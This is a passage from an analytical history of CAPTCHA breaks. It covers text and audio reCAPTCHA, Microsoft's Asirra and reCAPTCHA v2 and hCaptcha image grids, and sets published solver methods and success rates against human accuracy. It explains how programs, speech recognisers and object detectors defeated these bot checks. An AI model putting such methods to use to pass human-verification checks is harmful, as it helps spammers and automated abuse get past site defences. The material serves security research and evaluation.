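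Google's 2013 change is better evidence, because the company compared similar traffic immediately before and after it. Google replaced letters with six to eight digits and dropped 0, 1 and 7, which people confused with other digits. Visitors then asked for a new challenge 55% less often. Google saw no significant change in abuse, which Bursztein and colleagues attributed partly to its other defences. The company could use an easier test because it no longer relied on the text to stop programs.

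Distorted text is still hard for people to read on other sites. TechSpot reported that participants in a later University of California, Irvine, study read it with 50% to 84% accuracy, while bots read it almost perfectly in less than a second.

### When text reCAPTCHA ended

In December 2014, Google introduced reCAPTCHA v2, which let many visitors pass by ticking a box. Google shut down the text version in March 2018. The text version had launched in mid-2007, so it lasted between two and a half and almost eleven years, depending on what counts as its end.

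| What counts as the end | Date | Lifespan |
|---|---|---|
| A public solver passes more than 5% of challenges | December 2009 | 2½ years |
| A program reads the hardest words better than people do | December 2013 | 6½ years |
| The operator withdraws the scheme | March 2018 | almost 11 years |

The 2009 break meets every threshold from 0.01% to 5%. It also barely meets the break-even rule if the only cost counted is the computer, but not if the programmer's pay is included. The images that Wilkins's program could read were replaced within six weeks, and Decaptcha failed on their successors in 2011. If each revision counts as a new scheme, the 2009 break defeated only one version. Decaptcha's failure does not show that the later versions resisted every other solver.

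The 2018 date mainly reflects how long Google was willing to support websites that had not moved to v2. By then its own researchers had known for more than four years that a program could read the text. It is unknown when the text stopped keeping spammers out, because neither Google nor the attackers published the success rates of private solvers.

December 2013 is the best date for the end of text reCAPTCHA as a test of reading. The network had read the hardest images then available, in a sample large enough to leave little doubt. After earlier breaks, designers could make the letters harder to separate. But this network could read the text without separating the letters, and people were already struggling with the distortion.

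## Audio CAPTCHAs, 2008 to the present

Many large sites with text CAPTCHAs also offered a spoken version for visitors who could not see the screen. Researchers first formally tested the spoken versions in 2008 and broke all three schemes they tried. For several years, each attack needed a program trained on the specific scheme. By the end of 2018, a single request to a free speech-recognition service could solve Google's audio test about 90% of the time.

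### Why sites offer a spoken test

According to Dark Reading's *Audio Captchas Easy To Defeat*, the law requires some organisations, including government agencies in many countries, to offer an alternative to the visual test. *Attacks as Defenses* (Abdullah, Karlekar and colleagues, 2022) says that sites cannot simply drop audio CAPTCHAs, because the World Wide Web Consortium, which sets technical standards for the web, names them as a means of access.

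Few visitors choose audio CAPTCHAs. They made up 0.77% of challenges, or about 107,000, in the week of eBay records that Bursztein and colleagues obtained for their 2010 study of human accuracy. But if a site accepts either an audio or a picture answer, an attacker can choose whichever is easier to break. As *unCaptcha* points out, solving the audio challenge was enough to pass reCAPTCHA, so a better picture puzzle would not have kept out a program that could solve the audio.

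In a typical audio challenge, the visitor hears digits or letters read at irregular intervals over background noise and types them. The schemes in use in 2008 differed mainly in their speakers and noise. Google used one speaker, who read five to eight digits, said "once again" and repeated them, over other voices played backwards. Digg used a woman's voice over static or a sound like trickling water. reCAPTCHA used several speakers reading eight digits, also over backward speech.

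### Programs trained for one scheme

*Breaking Audio CAPTCHAs*, by Tam, Hyde and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon, reported the first formal test. The researchers included von Ahn, one of reCAPTCHA's creators. The team collected 1,000 challenges from each of Google, Digg and reCAPTCHA, using 900 from each site for training and 100 for testing. Their program cut out a short clip around each of the loudest moments in a recording, then classified the clip as a digit, a letter or noise.

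The best version of Tam and colleagues' program got every character right in 71% of Digg's audio challenges, 67% of Google's and 45% of reCAPTCHA's. reCAPTCHA accepted answers with one mistake, which raised the program's pass rate there to 58%, compared with 70% for people. Tam and colleagues considered a 5% success rate enough to break a scheme, and samples of 100 were large enough to show that the program was well above that rate on all three.

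As with text CAPTCHAs, much of the difference in difficulty came from segmentation. Digg's noise did not sound like speech and rarely produced loud peaks, so the program could find the letters easily. Backward voices, by contrast, produced false peaks. reCAPTCHA also had a larger set of background noises than Google, which reused the same one.

In March 2008, a security company claimed on its blog to have broken Google's audio test, but Tam and colleagues doubted that the company's method was fully automatic. Either way, people began publishing attacks on audio tests in 2008, and the tests may have been breakable from the start.

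In 2009, Bursztein and Bethard's *Decaptcha* compared a program built for eBay's audio CAPTCHA with a general speech recogniser. eBay's test joined six recorded digits, with different speakers and noise levels. Visitors could download the same challenge repeatedly in different voices, so one typed answer could label hundreds of recordings. The researchers collected more than 26,000 recordings and trained their program on 8,000 versions of eight challenges. It then solved 75.1% of 10,000 recordings from 50 other challenges.

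Sphinx, a leading open-source speech recogniser, solved at most 1.0% of the recordings and gave no answer to 96%. Its digit-recognition model solved only 0.3%. Bursztein and Bethard thought the general model did better because it was trained on a wider range of noise and pronunciation.

Sphinx's 1% success rate was still 100 times Microsoft's target, so Sphinx was of some use to an attacker. If eBay allowed ten downloads a day from each network address, an attacker with 10,000 addresses could have opened about 1,000 accounts a day with Sphinx, or about 75,000 with the custom program.

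*The Failure of Noise-Based Non-Continuous Audio Captchas* (Bursztein, Beauxis and colleagues, 2011) extended the method to six schemes, all using separate digits or letters. The program measured the recording's loudness over short windows. Steady hiss raises the loudness about equally throughout, and short, regular noises average out, so neither hides the peaks where someone speaks. Even for the hardest schemes, the program needed only about 300 labelled challenges and 20 minutes of training.

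The table compares the program with the human success rates that the 2010 study had estimated from how often listeners agreed.

| Audio scheme | People | Program, when it answered | Program, all challenges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorize.net | 59% | 89% | 89% |
| eBay | 63% | 83% | 71% |
| Microsoft | 38% | 49% | 39% |
| Yahoo | 68% | 45% | 45% |
| Digg | 38% | 41% | 41% |
| reCAPTCHA | 47% | 1.5% | 1.5% |

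The program did at least as well as people on four of the six schemes, though only barely on Microsoft's and Digg's. It did poorly on reCAPTCHA because that scheme mixed in decoy voices that were as loud as the digits and differed from them only in meaning. The researchers tested the program on 200 reCAPTCHA challenges, so its 1.5% success rate represents about three correct answers. That result is consistent with a true rate from 0.3% to 4.3%, so it doesn't show whether the program met the group's own 1% threshold for breaking reCAPTCHA.

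In 2011 the same Stanford group also attacked the text tests of Authorize.net, eBay, Digg and reCAPTCHA. When it answered, the audio program was right more often than the text program on all four sites, so the spoken option had made each site easier to attack.

### Why designers could not just add noise

People were already struggling with audio challenges. In the 2010 study, all three people who heard an audio challenge gave the same answer only 31% of the time, compared with 71% for images. The 31% figure may be too high, because the paper's separate figures for the eight audio schemes average 15%, and only this lower number is consistent with its estimate that people solved 52% of audio challenges.

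All three listeners agreed about 1% of the time on Google's, Microsoft's and Digg's tests. They had not been told whether to expect digits, letters or words, which probably lowered agreement. An audio challenge took 28 seconds on average, almost three times as long as an image challenge, and the workers gave up on about half of the audio tasks.

Bursztein and colleagues ran into the same problem when they needed labelled recordings for their 2011 study. They paid workers to transcribe 10,000 new challenges from each of Microsoft, Yahoo and reCAPTCHA, and three workers agreed on only about a tenth of them. They left out Google's test because they could not get reliable answers.

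They also generated 4.2 million artificial challenges to test how different kinds of noise affected their program. When the program answered, it was right more than 80% of the time under nearly every kind of regular noise, even when the noise was louder than the speech. They concluded that computers may handle constant and regular noise better than people do. The program did worse with music and other voices, and they recommended these for future designs because people can choose which voice to listen to. But reCAPTCHA already used decoy voices, and people failed its challenges about half the time.

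### Stiltwalker and the changes of 2012

Stiltwalker, the program that solved 99.1% of reCAPTCHA's audio challenges, combined a neural network trained on hand-labelled words with methods that exploited reCAPTCHA's limited stock of challenges. According to *Stiltwalker*, the account by the hackers, DC949, Google replaced the test at 14:00 on May 26, 2012, and they released the program at 16:30, two and a half hours later. Hackaday reported a gap of one hour. DC949 did not say how many challenges the 99.1% figure was based on.

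On June 30 the group released a second version of Stiltwalker that solved about 61% of the challenges then in use. Google responded the next day by bringing back the design it had introduced in May. By July 4 a third version was solving 59% of those challenges, and Google changed the test again on July 7.

These changes quickly disabled each program, but the tests were becoming too hard for people. The hackers tried 30 challenges from a later version by ear and got none right, so they had no correct answers to train on. They turned to five other audio tests and on July 26 reported success rates ranging from 56% on Slashdot's to nearly 100% on a smaller service's, with 95% on PayPal's.

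Google's audio test did not stay secure for long. *unCaptcha* cites a 2013 program that solved it 52% of the time using hidden Markov models, then a standard speech-recognition technique. That program, too, was built specifically for Google's test.

### When general speech recognition became enough

By 2017, Google was playing a recording of ten spoken digits to the visitors it trusted least. Each digit had its own background noise, but there was silence between them. The unCaptcha program split the recording at the silences and sent each digit to six general speech-recognition services. It converted words that sounded like digits, such as "free" for "three", and then took a weighted vote on the results. It solved 85% of 459 challenges from live websites, taking 5.4 seconds on average for recordings that lasted 19 seconds.

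Guessing "six" whenever the services failed to identify a digit added the last five percentage points. The researchers seem to have added this rule after studying their errors on the same challenges, so 80% may be a fairer figure. Google also allowed for human mistakes by accepting nine correct digits out of ten in reCAPTCHA, which helped the program a great deal. With 93.4% accuracy per digit and independent errors, the program would get all ten right only 51% of the time but at least nine right 86% of the time.

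Speech recognition had improved since 2009, but no single service could yet solve the challenges reliably. The best of the six would have passed about 10% of challenges, even after the program corrected its near-misses. Sphinx, one of the six, identified fewer than 7% of digits before correction. Two services together passed 47% of challenges, and four passed 78%. A 10% success rate breaks a scheme by most definitions, but an attacker who could tolerate few failures still needed to combine several services.

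Google then replaced the digits with short phrases. Tam and colleagues had proposed phrases in 2008 because context helps people understand distorted speech. *unCaptcha* had recommended a larger vocabulary as an immediate fix, but warned that phrases would not last because speech recognisers were also learning to use context.

Google's switch to spoken phrases did not keep its audio test secure for long. George Hughey, one of the researchers, told The Daily Swig (*‘Spot the bot’ just got harder*) that phrases made the attack easier because they were closer to the speech that speech-recognition services were designed for. The team warned Google in June 2018 and released its second program on December 31. According to The Register, the program needed only one request to one free service to reach about 90% accuracy. In January 2021, The Hacker News reported that Google's own speech-to-text service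 could still solve the test about 97% of the time.

The success rate of general speech recognition rose from about 1% on eBay's audio CAPTCHA in 2009 to about 90% on reCAPTCHA's in 2018. The two tests were different, and Google's switch to phrases made reCAPTCHA's easier for a recogniser. But an attacker no longer had to collect recordings, label them and train a program, which had been most of the work in the earlier attacks.

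### Audio tests in 2025 and 2026

Attackers can now run speech recognisers on their own computers. *Aura-CAPTCHA* cites an evaluation in which the smallest version of Whisper, OpenAI's freely available recogniser, solved 97% of digit challenges. Commercial services reached 99% for less than one cent per challenge. They may still cost more than human workers, who charge as little as a tenth of a cent, but running a small model locally avoids the fee.

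In *Robust CAPTCHA Using Audio Illusions in the Era of Large Language Models*, Ding, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested seven audio designs with 30 challenges each. They used three open audio-language models, which can follow spoken or written instructions about a recording, and two OpenAI transcription models whose output went to a language model. Each model ran with two kinds of prompt. Three people also tried every challenge.

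| Design | What the visitor hears | Success rate of the AI solvers | Challenges that all three people solved on the first try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geetest | Numbers without noise | 93–100% | 100% |
| Google | Distorted speech over noise | 70–97% | 23% |
| Character | Digits, one of which the visitor has to count | 17–97% | 50% |
| Math | A spoken arithmetic problem | 0–63% | 80% |
| MTCaptcha | Numbers over music | 10–47% | 80% |
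| Arkose Labs | Sounds to identify and classify | 3–47% | 77% |
| Telephone | Telephone-quality speech over noise | 3–30% | 23% |

The paper presents the last column as human success rates, but it counts a challenge as solved on the first try only if all three people solved it on their first try. If their results were independent, 23% for Google would mean each person succeeded about 62% of the time, which is still below every AI result on Google's test. Samples of 30 are too small to rank the designs precisely, but the best solver passed at least 30% of challenges on each design, far above the usual thresholds for calling a CAPTCHA broken. The three open models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

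*Moravec's Paradox* (2025) describes 131 deliberately difficult audio clips, some with several people speaking from different directions. A GPT-4 audio model transcribed 6.9% of them correctly, and the best version of Whisper tested transcribed 4.6%. These rates are low for a speech recogniser, but an attacker who can retry easily might accept them. A website would also need clips that ordinary visitors can understand.

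Researchers have proposed two ways to widen the gap between how well people and programs solve audio CAPTCHAs. Abdullah and colleagues suggested altering the recordings with techniques already used to make speech recognisers transcribe audio wrongly. Ding and colleagues instead reduced speech to a few changing tones. People can understand this "sine-wave speech" if they hear the original first, so in their test the user hears a clear clip and picks which of several altered clips matches it. Everyone in their trial passed on the first attempt, and the speech models solved none of the 30 challenges.

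Those thirty failures show only that a solver's true success rate is probably below 10%. Visitors choose from a small set of clips, so even random guesses should sometimes succeed, and the models may have failed to give usable answers at all. A much simpler program that compared loudness solved every challenge until the designers added random changes to the sound. The designers did not test against a model trained on sine-wave speech.

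Arkose Labs asks visitors to classify sounds instead of transcribing them, and MTCaptcha plays music behind the numbers, much as the 2011 study recommended. Both resisted the AI solvers better than Google's test did, and people found them easier. Geetest uses clear speech that almost any recogniser can transcribe, so its audio challenge alone does little to stop programs.

Google has kept an audio challenge as an alternative to its new phone check. A program can request the audio challenge too, unless Google withholds it from visitors its risk analysis flags as suspicious.

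## Asirra, the cats-and-dogs test, 2007 to 2014

Asirra showed visitors twelve photographs of cats and dogs and asked them to pick out the cats. Its designers at Microsoft released it in March 2007 and thought only a major advance in machine vision would threaten it. A year later, a program built with standard techniques could solve one challenge in ten. By February 2014 the best program could tell the animals apart about as well as people could, and the service closed that October.

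### An archive that volunteers had already sorted

Asirra stands for Animal Species Image Recognition for Restricting Access. Visitors pointed at a small photograph to enlarge it and clicked it to mark it as a cat. The team posted the code on its website for any site to use.

A text CAPTCHA needs no stored collection, because the program that generates the random string already has the answer. In 2007 a photo test could not work this way, since a program able to label new photographs could also have passed the test. People had to label the photographs, and the collection had to be too large for an attacker to copy. John Douceur, one of Asirra's designers, told The Spokesman-Review that if he used only 15 or so pictures, someone could spend a weekend sorting them into a database. Heilmann (2007) compared Asirra to two existing photo tests, KittenAuth and HotCaptcha, and pointed out that blind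 visitors could not use any of the three.

The new element was the source of the photographs, a website called Petfinder that finds homes for animals. Volunteers at thousands of shelters had already labelled millions of its pictures as cats or dogs. Elson and colleagues got access to three million of them in return for putting an "adopt me" link under each one. Petfinder added nearly 10,000 more every day.

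The archive was too large to sort in a weekend, but paying people to sort it would have been cheap. The solving service DeCaptcher later charged $4 per thousand Asirra challenges. At that price, workers could have labelled three million photographs, twelve at a time, for about $1,000, and each day's new photographs for a little over $3, plus the added cost of their mistakes.

### What the designers' figures include

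Elson and colleagues reported that people could solve Asirra 99.6% of the time in under 30 seconds, and that computers would have at best a 1 in 54,000 chance of solving it. Both figures seem to include the effect of safeguards designed to widen the gap between human and computer success rates.

One safeguard, partial credit, helps people who make a single mistake. A visitor who sorts eleven of the twelve photographs correctly does not pass, but the server records the result and lets them in if they get at least eleven right on the next challenge. Microsoft's *Human performance in human interactive proofs using partial credit*, a patent by the same group, reports that partial credit cut the share of people who failed two challenges in a row from 2.8% to 0.4%. The 99.6% in the paper is therefore probably the share of people who pass within two challenges with partial credit.

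If attempts are independent, a 2.8% chance of failing two challenges in a row means a 17% chance of failing any one challenge, so about 83% of people pass on the first try. This corresponds to sorting 98.5% of individual photographs correctly. At that accuracy, partial credit would leave 0.4% of people still failing after two challenges, which matches the figure in the patent.

Partial credit does little for a program that guesses. Let *p* be the chance of sorting one photograph correctly. The chance of getting all twelve right is *a* = *p*^12, and the chance of exactly one mistake is *b* = 12 × *p*^11 × (1 − *p*). Under the partial credit rules, the average number of attempts for each pass is

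(1 + *b*) / (*a* + *b* × (*a* + *b*)).

With partial credit, someone guessing at random would need an average of 3,957 attempts to pass, compared with 4,096 without it. If the server accepted every answer with one mistake, random guessing would succeed once in 315 attempts.

The other safeguard is the token bucket, which makes a visitor who has run out of tokens answer correctly twice within a few attempts. The refill is the number of tokens a correct answer adds. In the design by Elson and colleagues, a new session starts with the tokens its network address has left, so a program can't get more by opening new sessions.

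Suppose that a solver passes a share *s* of challenges and that the refill is *r*. Once its first tokens are gone, it has to be right once to earn *r* more attempts, and each of these succeeds with probability *s*. In the long run it gets through on a share

*r* × *s*²

of its attempts. With a refill of five, a coin-flipper gets through once in about 3.4 million attempts, the figure in the patent application. People hardly notice the rule. The application calculates that someone who passes 99% of challenges would fail to produce the second correct answer only once in ten billion cases. For someone who passes 83%, it would be about once in 7,600.

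The 1 in 54,000 estimate appears to combine both safeguards with a guess about machine vision. According to the page for a later contest, reproduced on the dataset site Hugging Face, vision experts in an informal poll thought it would be difficult to sort more than 60% of the photographs correctly without a major advance. A program with 60% accuracy solves 0.6^12 of challenges, or one in 459. Partial credit raises the odds to one in 404, and a token bucket with a refill of three lowers them to 3/404², or about one in 54,400. The published abstract doesn't give the refill, but three fits the estimate closely, while five would give about one in 33,000.

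Even without safeguards, people would have had an 83% chance of passing a challenge under the designers' assumptions, and programs a 0.2% chance. The 0.2% depended entirely on the assumption that a program would classify each image correctly 60% of the time.

### Why moderate accuracy was enough

A program passes a challenge only if it sorts all twelve photographs correctly, so if errors are independent, its success rate is its accuracy on one photograph raised to the twelfth power. Independence is more plausible here than for text CAPTCHAs, because Asirra's photographs came from different people and showed different animals, whereas the same clutter can affect several letters at once.

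Because the success rate is the twelfth power of the accuracy on single photographs, a weak program is almost useless, but the success rate rises quickly as accuracy improves. Increasing the accuracy from 60% to 82.7% multiplies the success rate by 47. The table shows the accuracy a solver needed to meet each threshold that researchers have used for calling a scheme broken.

| Threshold for a break | Accuracy needed on one photograph | First published result to reach it |
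|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 46.4% | None needed, since coin-flipping gives 50% |
| 0.6% | 65.3% | Golle, March 2008 |
| 1% | 68.1% | Golle, March 2008 |
| 5% | 77.9% | Golle, March 2008 |
| 50% | 94.4% | Winner of the Kaggle contest, February 2014 |

A site could have kept random guessing below the 0.01% target by showing 14 photographs instead of 12. Against a program that classified each photograph with 60% accuracy, it would have needed 19, and people would still have passed about 75% of the time. Adding photographs would not have been practical against a much better program, though. At 82.7% accuracy, the site would have needed 49, and fewer than half of people would have sorted them all correctly.

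### Golle's program, 2008

Philippe Golle's preprint reached an online archive of cryptography papers on March 24, 2008, about five months after the designers presented Asirra at a conference. Golle reported that his program sorted 82.7% of Asirra's photographs correctly and would solve 10.3% of challenges.

The program recorded the colours in different areas of each photograph and the textures it contained, then passed these measurements to support-vector machines, which learn from labelled examples where to draw the boundary between two classes. It did not look for parts of an animal, such as ears or noses. Its methods were already in wide use, so it was not the major advance that the experts had thought necessary.

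Golle trained a program on 8,000 of Asirra's photographs, less than 0.3% of the archive, and tested it on another 2,000. The archive's size protected Asirra from an attacker who memorised the pictures, but not from a program that could learn from a small sample what cats and dogs tend to look like.

With 2,000 test photographs, the true accuracy was plausibly between 81% and 84.4%, which gives a success rate of 8% to 13%. Another version of Golle's abstract describes a single support-vector machine with 80.6% accuracy, enough to solve 7.5% of challenges. All of these success rates are above 5%.

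By the economic definition, Golle's program would have beaten paid workers at DeCaptcher's later price if 1,000 attempts cost less than about 41 cents, excluding the cost of writing it. The distorted-text solver that Motoyama and colleagues tested in 2010 cost about 14 cents per 1,000 attempts, including the computer. Golle's program may have been slower or faster, so this suggests only that automation could have been cheaper than paid workers.

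### Whether the safeguards could have saved it

Despite this result, Golle argues in the preprint that Asirra, with appropriate safeguards, still offered "an appealing balance between usability and security". In the later abstract, he recommends the token bucket and advises against partial credit, which weakened the test considerably.

Partial credit had become a problem because it helps accurate programs more than guessers. The designers had tested it against guessing, where it did little harm. By their formula, it raises a random guesser's success rate by only 3.5% and that of a program with 60% accuracy by 14%, because such programs seldom come within one photograph of a perfect answer. Golle's program made exactly one mistake in about a quarter of challenges, so partial credit would have raised its success rate by half, from about 10% to 15.5%.

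The token bucket was more useful. With a refill of three and no partial credit, Golle's program would have passed on about 3.2% of its attempts once it had used up its first tokens. The strictest possible rule, two correct answers in a row, would have reduced this to about 1.1%, but people would have passed only 69% of the time.

So even the strictest token bucket would have left the program just above the 1% threshold and about 100 times above Microsoft's original target. Golle's recommendation makes sense for a site that can accept some automated sign-ups and limits attempts in other ways, but less so for a large e-mail provider facing an attacker with thousands of network addresses.

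The token bucket also stops working against a program that passes more than a third of challenges, because with a refill of three, the program earns tokens faster than it spends them. To pass a third of challenges, it has to sort about 91% of photographs correctly.

### Finding the face, 2012

In 2012 Parkhi, Vedaldi and colleagues passed that point with a program, described in *Cats and Dogs*, that sorted 92.9% of Asirra's photographs correctly. The group, based in Oxford and Hyderabad, mainly wanted to identify breeds and used Asirra as an additional test.

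The program looked for the animal's face. Cats and dogs bend and curl up in too many ways for programs of the time to model their whole bodies reliably, but their faces keep much the same shape. The researchers trained one detector on cat faces and another on dog faces. Each detector had a template for the whole head, connected as if by springs to eight smaller templates for its parts. The program moved the parts to match the edges in the photograph, with a penalty for stretching the springs too far. A support-vector machine then compared the best cat score with the best dog score.

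On the group's own photographs, the face detectors alone were right 94.2% of the time, and a program that used only texture was right 82.6% of the time. The second figure is almost the same as Golle's result with colour and texture on Asirra. The two sets of photographs differ, but the comparison suggests that most of the improvement since 2008 came from recognising shape.

Parkhi and colleagues trained their detectors without Asirra's photographs, which they used only for testing. They had collected 7,349 pictures of 37 breeds from pet owners' websites, Flickr and Google's image search. An attacker therefore did not need labelled examples from Petfinder, and keeping the archive secret would not have helped.

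The test covered 24,990 photographs that Microsoft had released for research, so sampling error is small. Parkhi and colleagues put the chance of passing a challenge at 42%, which is 93% raised to the twelfth power. Using 92.9% gives 41.3%. They also quote 9.2% for Golle's program, which corresponds to an accuracy of 82%, whereas Golle reported 10.3%.

### The Kaggle contest, 2013 to 2014

On September 25, 2013, Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, opened a contest to sort Asirra's photographs. The organisers wanted to test the latest methods and asked entrants, "Can you crack the CAPTCHA?" The prize was a $76 donation to an animal charity, according to *Kaggle Contest Aims to Separate Cats from Dogs* (Lopez, 2013).

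Within about two weeks, one entrant had scored 96.7%, enough to solve 67% of challenges. The next best score was 85.7%, and Lopez reports that the gap raised questions about the leader's methods. One member of Kaggle's forum had already dismissed the contest as an exercise in catching cheats. The October score is therefore weak evidence of what programs could do at the time.

The contest ended on February 1, 2014. Pierre Sermanet won with 98.9%, according to KDnuggets' *Deep Learning Wins Dogs vs Cats competition on Kaggle*. He used OverFeat, a deep-learning library he had written during his doctorate. It was built on convolutional neural networks, the same general method that Microsoft had used to read letters ten years earlier, but with many more layers. A deep network learns from photographs which features to use, whereas Golle had chosen which colours and textures to measure, and Parkhi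 and colleagues had told their program to look for faces. The runner-up also appears to have used features from a convolutional network, one developed at Berkeley.

| Solver | Date | Photographs sorted correctly | Challenges solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin-flipping | any | 50% | 0.024% |
| Designers' assumption | 2007 | 60% | 0.2% |
| Golle | March 2008 | 82.7% | 10.3% |
| Parkhi and colleagues | 2012 | 92.9% | 41% |
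| Sermanet | February 2014 | 98.9% | 88% |
| People on the first try | 2007 | about 98.5% | about 83% |

The figures in the last column are calculated from accuracy on single photographs, except the human figures, which come from how often people failed two challenges. None of the solvers had to pass a live challenge. Sermanet's program did slightly better than people probably did in 2007, but the difference is too small, and the human estimate too indirect, to show which was better. At this level, neither partial credit nor a token bucket could have distinguished the program from a person.

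### Use, abuse and closure

A trial version of Asirra was online by March 14, 2007, when Heilmann commented on it. Elson and colleagues offered a plug-in for the blogging software WordPress on April 10. Asirra had therefore been public for about a year when Golle's result appeared, and it stayed in service for another six and a half years.

There seems to be no public report of a program passing Asirra in bulk on a live site. The only well-documented service selling answers, DeCaptcher, relied on people. An attacker with a working program would have had good reason to keep it quiet. However, some people who ran small websites thought that Asirra still kept bots out years after Golle had broken it. Costello (2012) suggested it for a wiki about web technology because bots were getting past the wiki's arithmetic test and had "a hard time identifying cats from dogs". In May 2013, a contributor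 to the discussion *Update problems* (Chase, Rednaxela and Voidious, 2013) said that Asirra had completely stopped spam registrations on another wiki, which had been getting about one a day.

Another contributor to that discussion offered a likely explanation. Spammers used generic tools on small wikis and had no reason to adapt them to one site, so even a slightly unusual test would defeat many of them. Asirra's record on these wikis therefore shows little about how hard it was to solve, because a test can keep working at sites that nobody thinks worth attacking individually.

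Around the same time, AlisonW's request *Replacement of current CAPTCHA* proposed Asirra for Mozilla's wiki, where the existing test was not working well. AlisonW saw an advantage in a test that did not depend on the visitor's language, but Mozilla closed the request without making the change.

On September 2, 2014, Justin Clift turned on Asirra to stop bots from registering on the wiki of Gluster, a data-storage project. Clift (2014), in *Spambot hitting new Mediawiki setup?*, expected far fewer bot accounts "in theory". Five weeks later, a colleague in an exchange with Clift (2014), in *gluster wiki*, quoted a warning on the registration page that Asirra was "closing permanently on October 6, 2014". The notice included instructions for site owners to switch to a different CAPTCHA but gave no reason for the closure. Asirra closed eight months after the Kaggle result, but the timing alone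 does not show that the result caused the closure.

Some sites missed the notice. On the wiki of phpMyAdmin, a database tool, the registration form failed with an error because Asirra was gone. Nobody there noticed until a student tried to open an account in late April 2015, almost seven months after the shutdown. Čihař then replaced Asirra with reCAPTCHA (*GSoC 2015*, 2015).

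## Image grids: reCAPTCHA v2 and hCaptcha, 2014 to the present

Google launched reCAPTCHA v2 on December 3, 2014, and by March 2016 researchers had published a program that solved 71% of its picture challenges. Google changed the pictures, other researchers solved the new ones, and the service is still in use in 2026. These breaks are harder to measure than earlier ones, because a program's success depends partly on how much Google trusts the browser it runs in.

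### A checkbox, a score and a grid

According to The Next Web's *Meet Google's ambitious new CAPTCHA* (2014), Google began work on a replacement for distorted text about a year and a half before launching it, when it found that computers could read the text almost perfectly. The new version asks visitors to tick a box to confirm they are not robots. Google's *Are you a robot?* (2014) promised that a significant number of people would have to do nothing more.

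Ticking the box sends Google information about the browser, along with any Google cookie, a small file that lets the company recognise a browser that has used its services before. Google's risk analysis turns this into a confidence score. Visitors with a high score pass at once, and the rest get a grid of pictures.

At first the grid showed a sample picture and nine candidates, and the visitor chose those with similar content. Later versions name an object, such as a bus, and show either nine separate pictures or one picture cut into sixteen squares. In a third version, a new picture replaces each one the visitor clicks, until no buses are left.

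At first, the most suspicious visitors got heavily distorted text instead. Programs could already read such text better than people could, so Google was probably using it against paid workers.

### Labelling the pictures, 2016

Sivakorn, Polakis and Keromytis published the first break in March 2016, 15 months after the launch, in their paper *I Am Robot*. Their program sent each picture to an online service that describes photographs in keywords. For a photo of a glass of wine, the service might return "red wine", "glass" and "drink". The program compared these keywords with the hint in the challenge, such as "wine", and chose the three pictures that matched best. It also used Google's reverse image search and a collection of 3,000 pictures that the researchers had labelled, which helped because Google often reused pictures.

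The program solved 70.78% of 2,235 live challenges in an average of 19.2 seconds. The researchers also sent 700 stored challenges to the solving service DeCaptcher, whose workers got 321 right, or 46%.

An offline version of the program solved 41.6% of challenges, taking 20.9 seconds per challenge. With the same computer and electricity costs as for the 2010 text solver, a thousand correct answers would cost about 60 cents, compared with DeCaptcher's price of $2. The grid was therefore already broken in the economic sense, not counting the programmers' time.

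Google's lenient marking helped attackers a great deal. It accepted an answer that contained all the right pictures and one wrong one, and 74% of the challenges that the researchers examined had only two right pictures. Picking three of the nine pictures at random would pass one in twelve of those challenges and about 6.5% of all challenges, which is enough to break the grid even by the 5% standard. The best labelling service found the exact answer in 40% of stored challenges, but its answers were acceptable under Google's rules in up to 61%.

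The researchers also attacked a similar test that Facebook gave to members who sent suspicious links. Their program solved 83.5% of 200 challenges. Facebook's pictures were sharper than Google's, and the wrong pictures were unrelated to the right ones, whereas Google would mix one kind of food with others.

The checkbox was weaker than the grid. Google's risk analysis accepted any browser with an old enough cookie, even if the cookie had no browsing history. The researchers passed the checkbox more than 50,000 times a day from a single network address. After they reported this, Google changed the risk analysis, removed the sample picture and stopped marking answers leniently.

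### Street scenes and object detectors, 2019 to 2020

By 2019 Google had replaced pictures of food and pets with street scenes. Many earlier methods failed on these because one square might contain a car, a crossing and a traffic light, and a single bus might stretch across several squares. Hossen, Tu and colleagues (2020), in *An Object Detection based Solver for Google's Image reCAPTCHA v2*, tried four commercial labelling services on 100 live challenges each, and the services solved only 19% to 47%. The researchers' own classifier, trained on more than 98,000 pictures, solved 21%. They report that Weng and colleagues had solved 79% of the 2018 version with a similar method.

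Hossen and colleagues then turned to an object detector, a program that finds each object in a picture, names it and draws a box around it. Their solver selected every square that the box touched. They trained one detector on a public collection of everyday photographs, and another on 6,900 pictures of objects that the collection lacked, such as chimneys and crosswalks. The detectors had few objects to learn, because the 10,385 challenges that the researchers collected in 2019 used only 19 kinds, and the five most common accounted for more than three quarters of the challenges.

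The solver passed 656 of 788 live challenges, or 83.25%, in an average of 19.9 seconds. It did worse when new pictures replaced the ones it clicked, passing 62 of 87, or 71%. Five services that employed people each received 500 challenges. They solved between 67% and 98% of them, but took 73 to 131 seconds.

Google had also begun to blur some pictures and add noise to them. In 52 very noisy pictures, the detectors found 114 of the 203 target objects. After training on noisy examples, they found 167, so the defence was fairly easy to overcome. The researchers told Google about the solver in August 2019, and it still worked in March 2020.

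### hCaptcha, 2021

hCaptcha, run by a company called Intuition Machines, uses visitors' answers to label pictures for companies that train AI systems, and pays the websites that display the test. In April 2020 the internet company Cloudflare switched to it from reCAPTCHA, citing privacy and cost.

A year later, Hossen and Hei reported solving 259 of 270 live hCaptcha challenges, or 95.9%, in an average of 18.8 seconds. They ran the program with only 2 gigabytes of memory and no graphics processor, to show that an attacker needed very little equipment. In 5,000 challenges they had found only nine kinds of object, all included in a public collection of labelled photographs. They took 45,000 pictures from that collection and trained a small neural network on them in less than two and a half hours.

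The network named just over 88% of its test pictures correctly. At that rate, it would get all nine pictures in a grid right only 32% of the time, and at least eight right 70% of the time. Even the higher figure is well below 95.9%. The main reason for the difference is probably that the program didn't need to name every picture correctly. If the challenge asked for boats, it could mistake a bus for a truck without affecting its answer.

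hCaptcha's pictures were also easier than Google's. Commercial labelling services from Google, Microsoft and Amazon solved 92% to 98% of hCaptcha challenges, but only 19% to 47% on reCAPTCHA. An attacker could therefore break hCaptcha without training anything.

### What a success rate measures here

In reCAPTCHA v2, risk analysis affects who sees a grid, how hard it is, and whether a correct answer is enough. The same correct answer may let one visitor in but give another visitor a new grid. A solver's success rate therefore depends on more than how well it recognizes images, whereas researchers could estimate its success rate on distorted text from how well it separated and read the letters.

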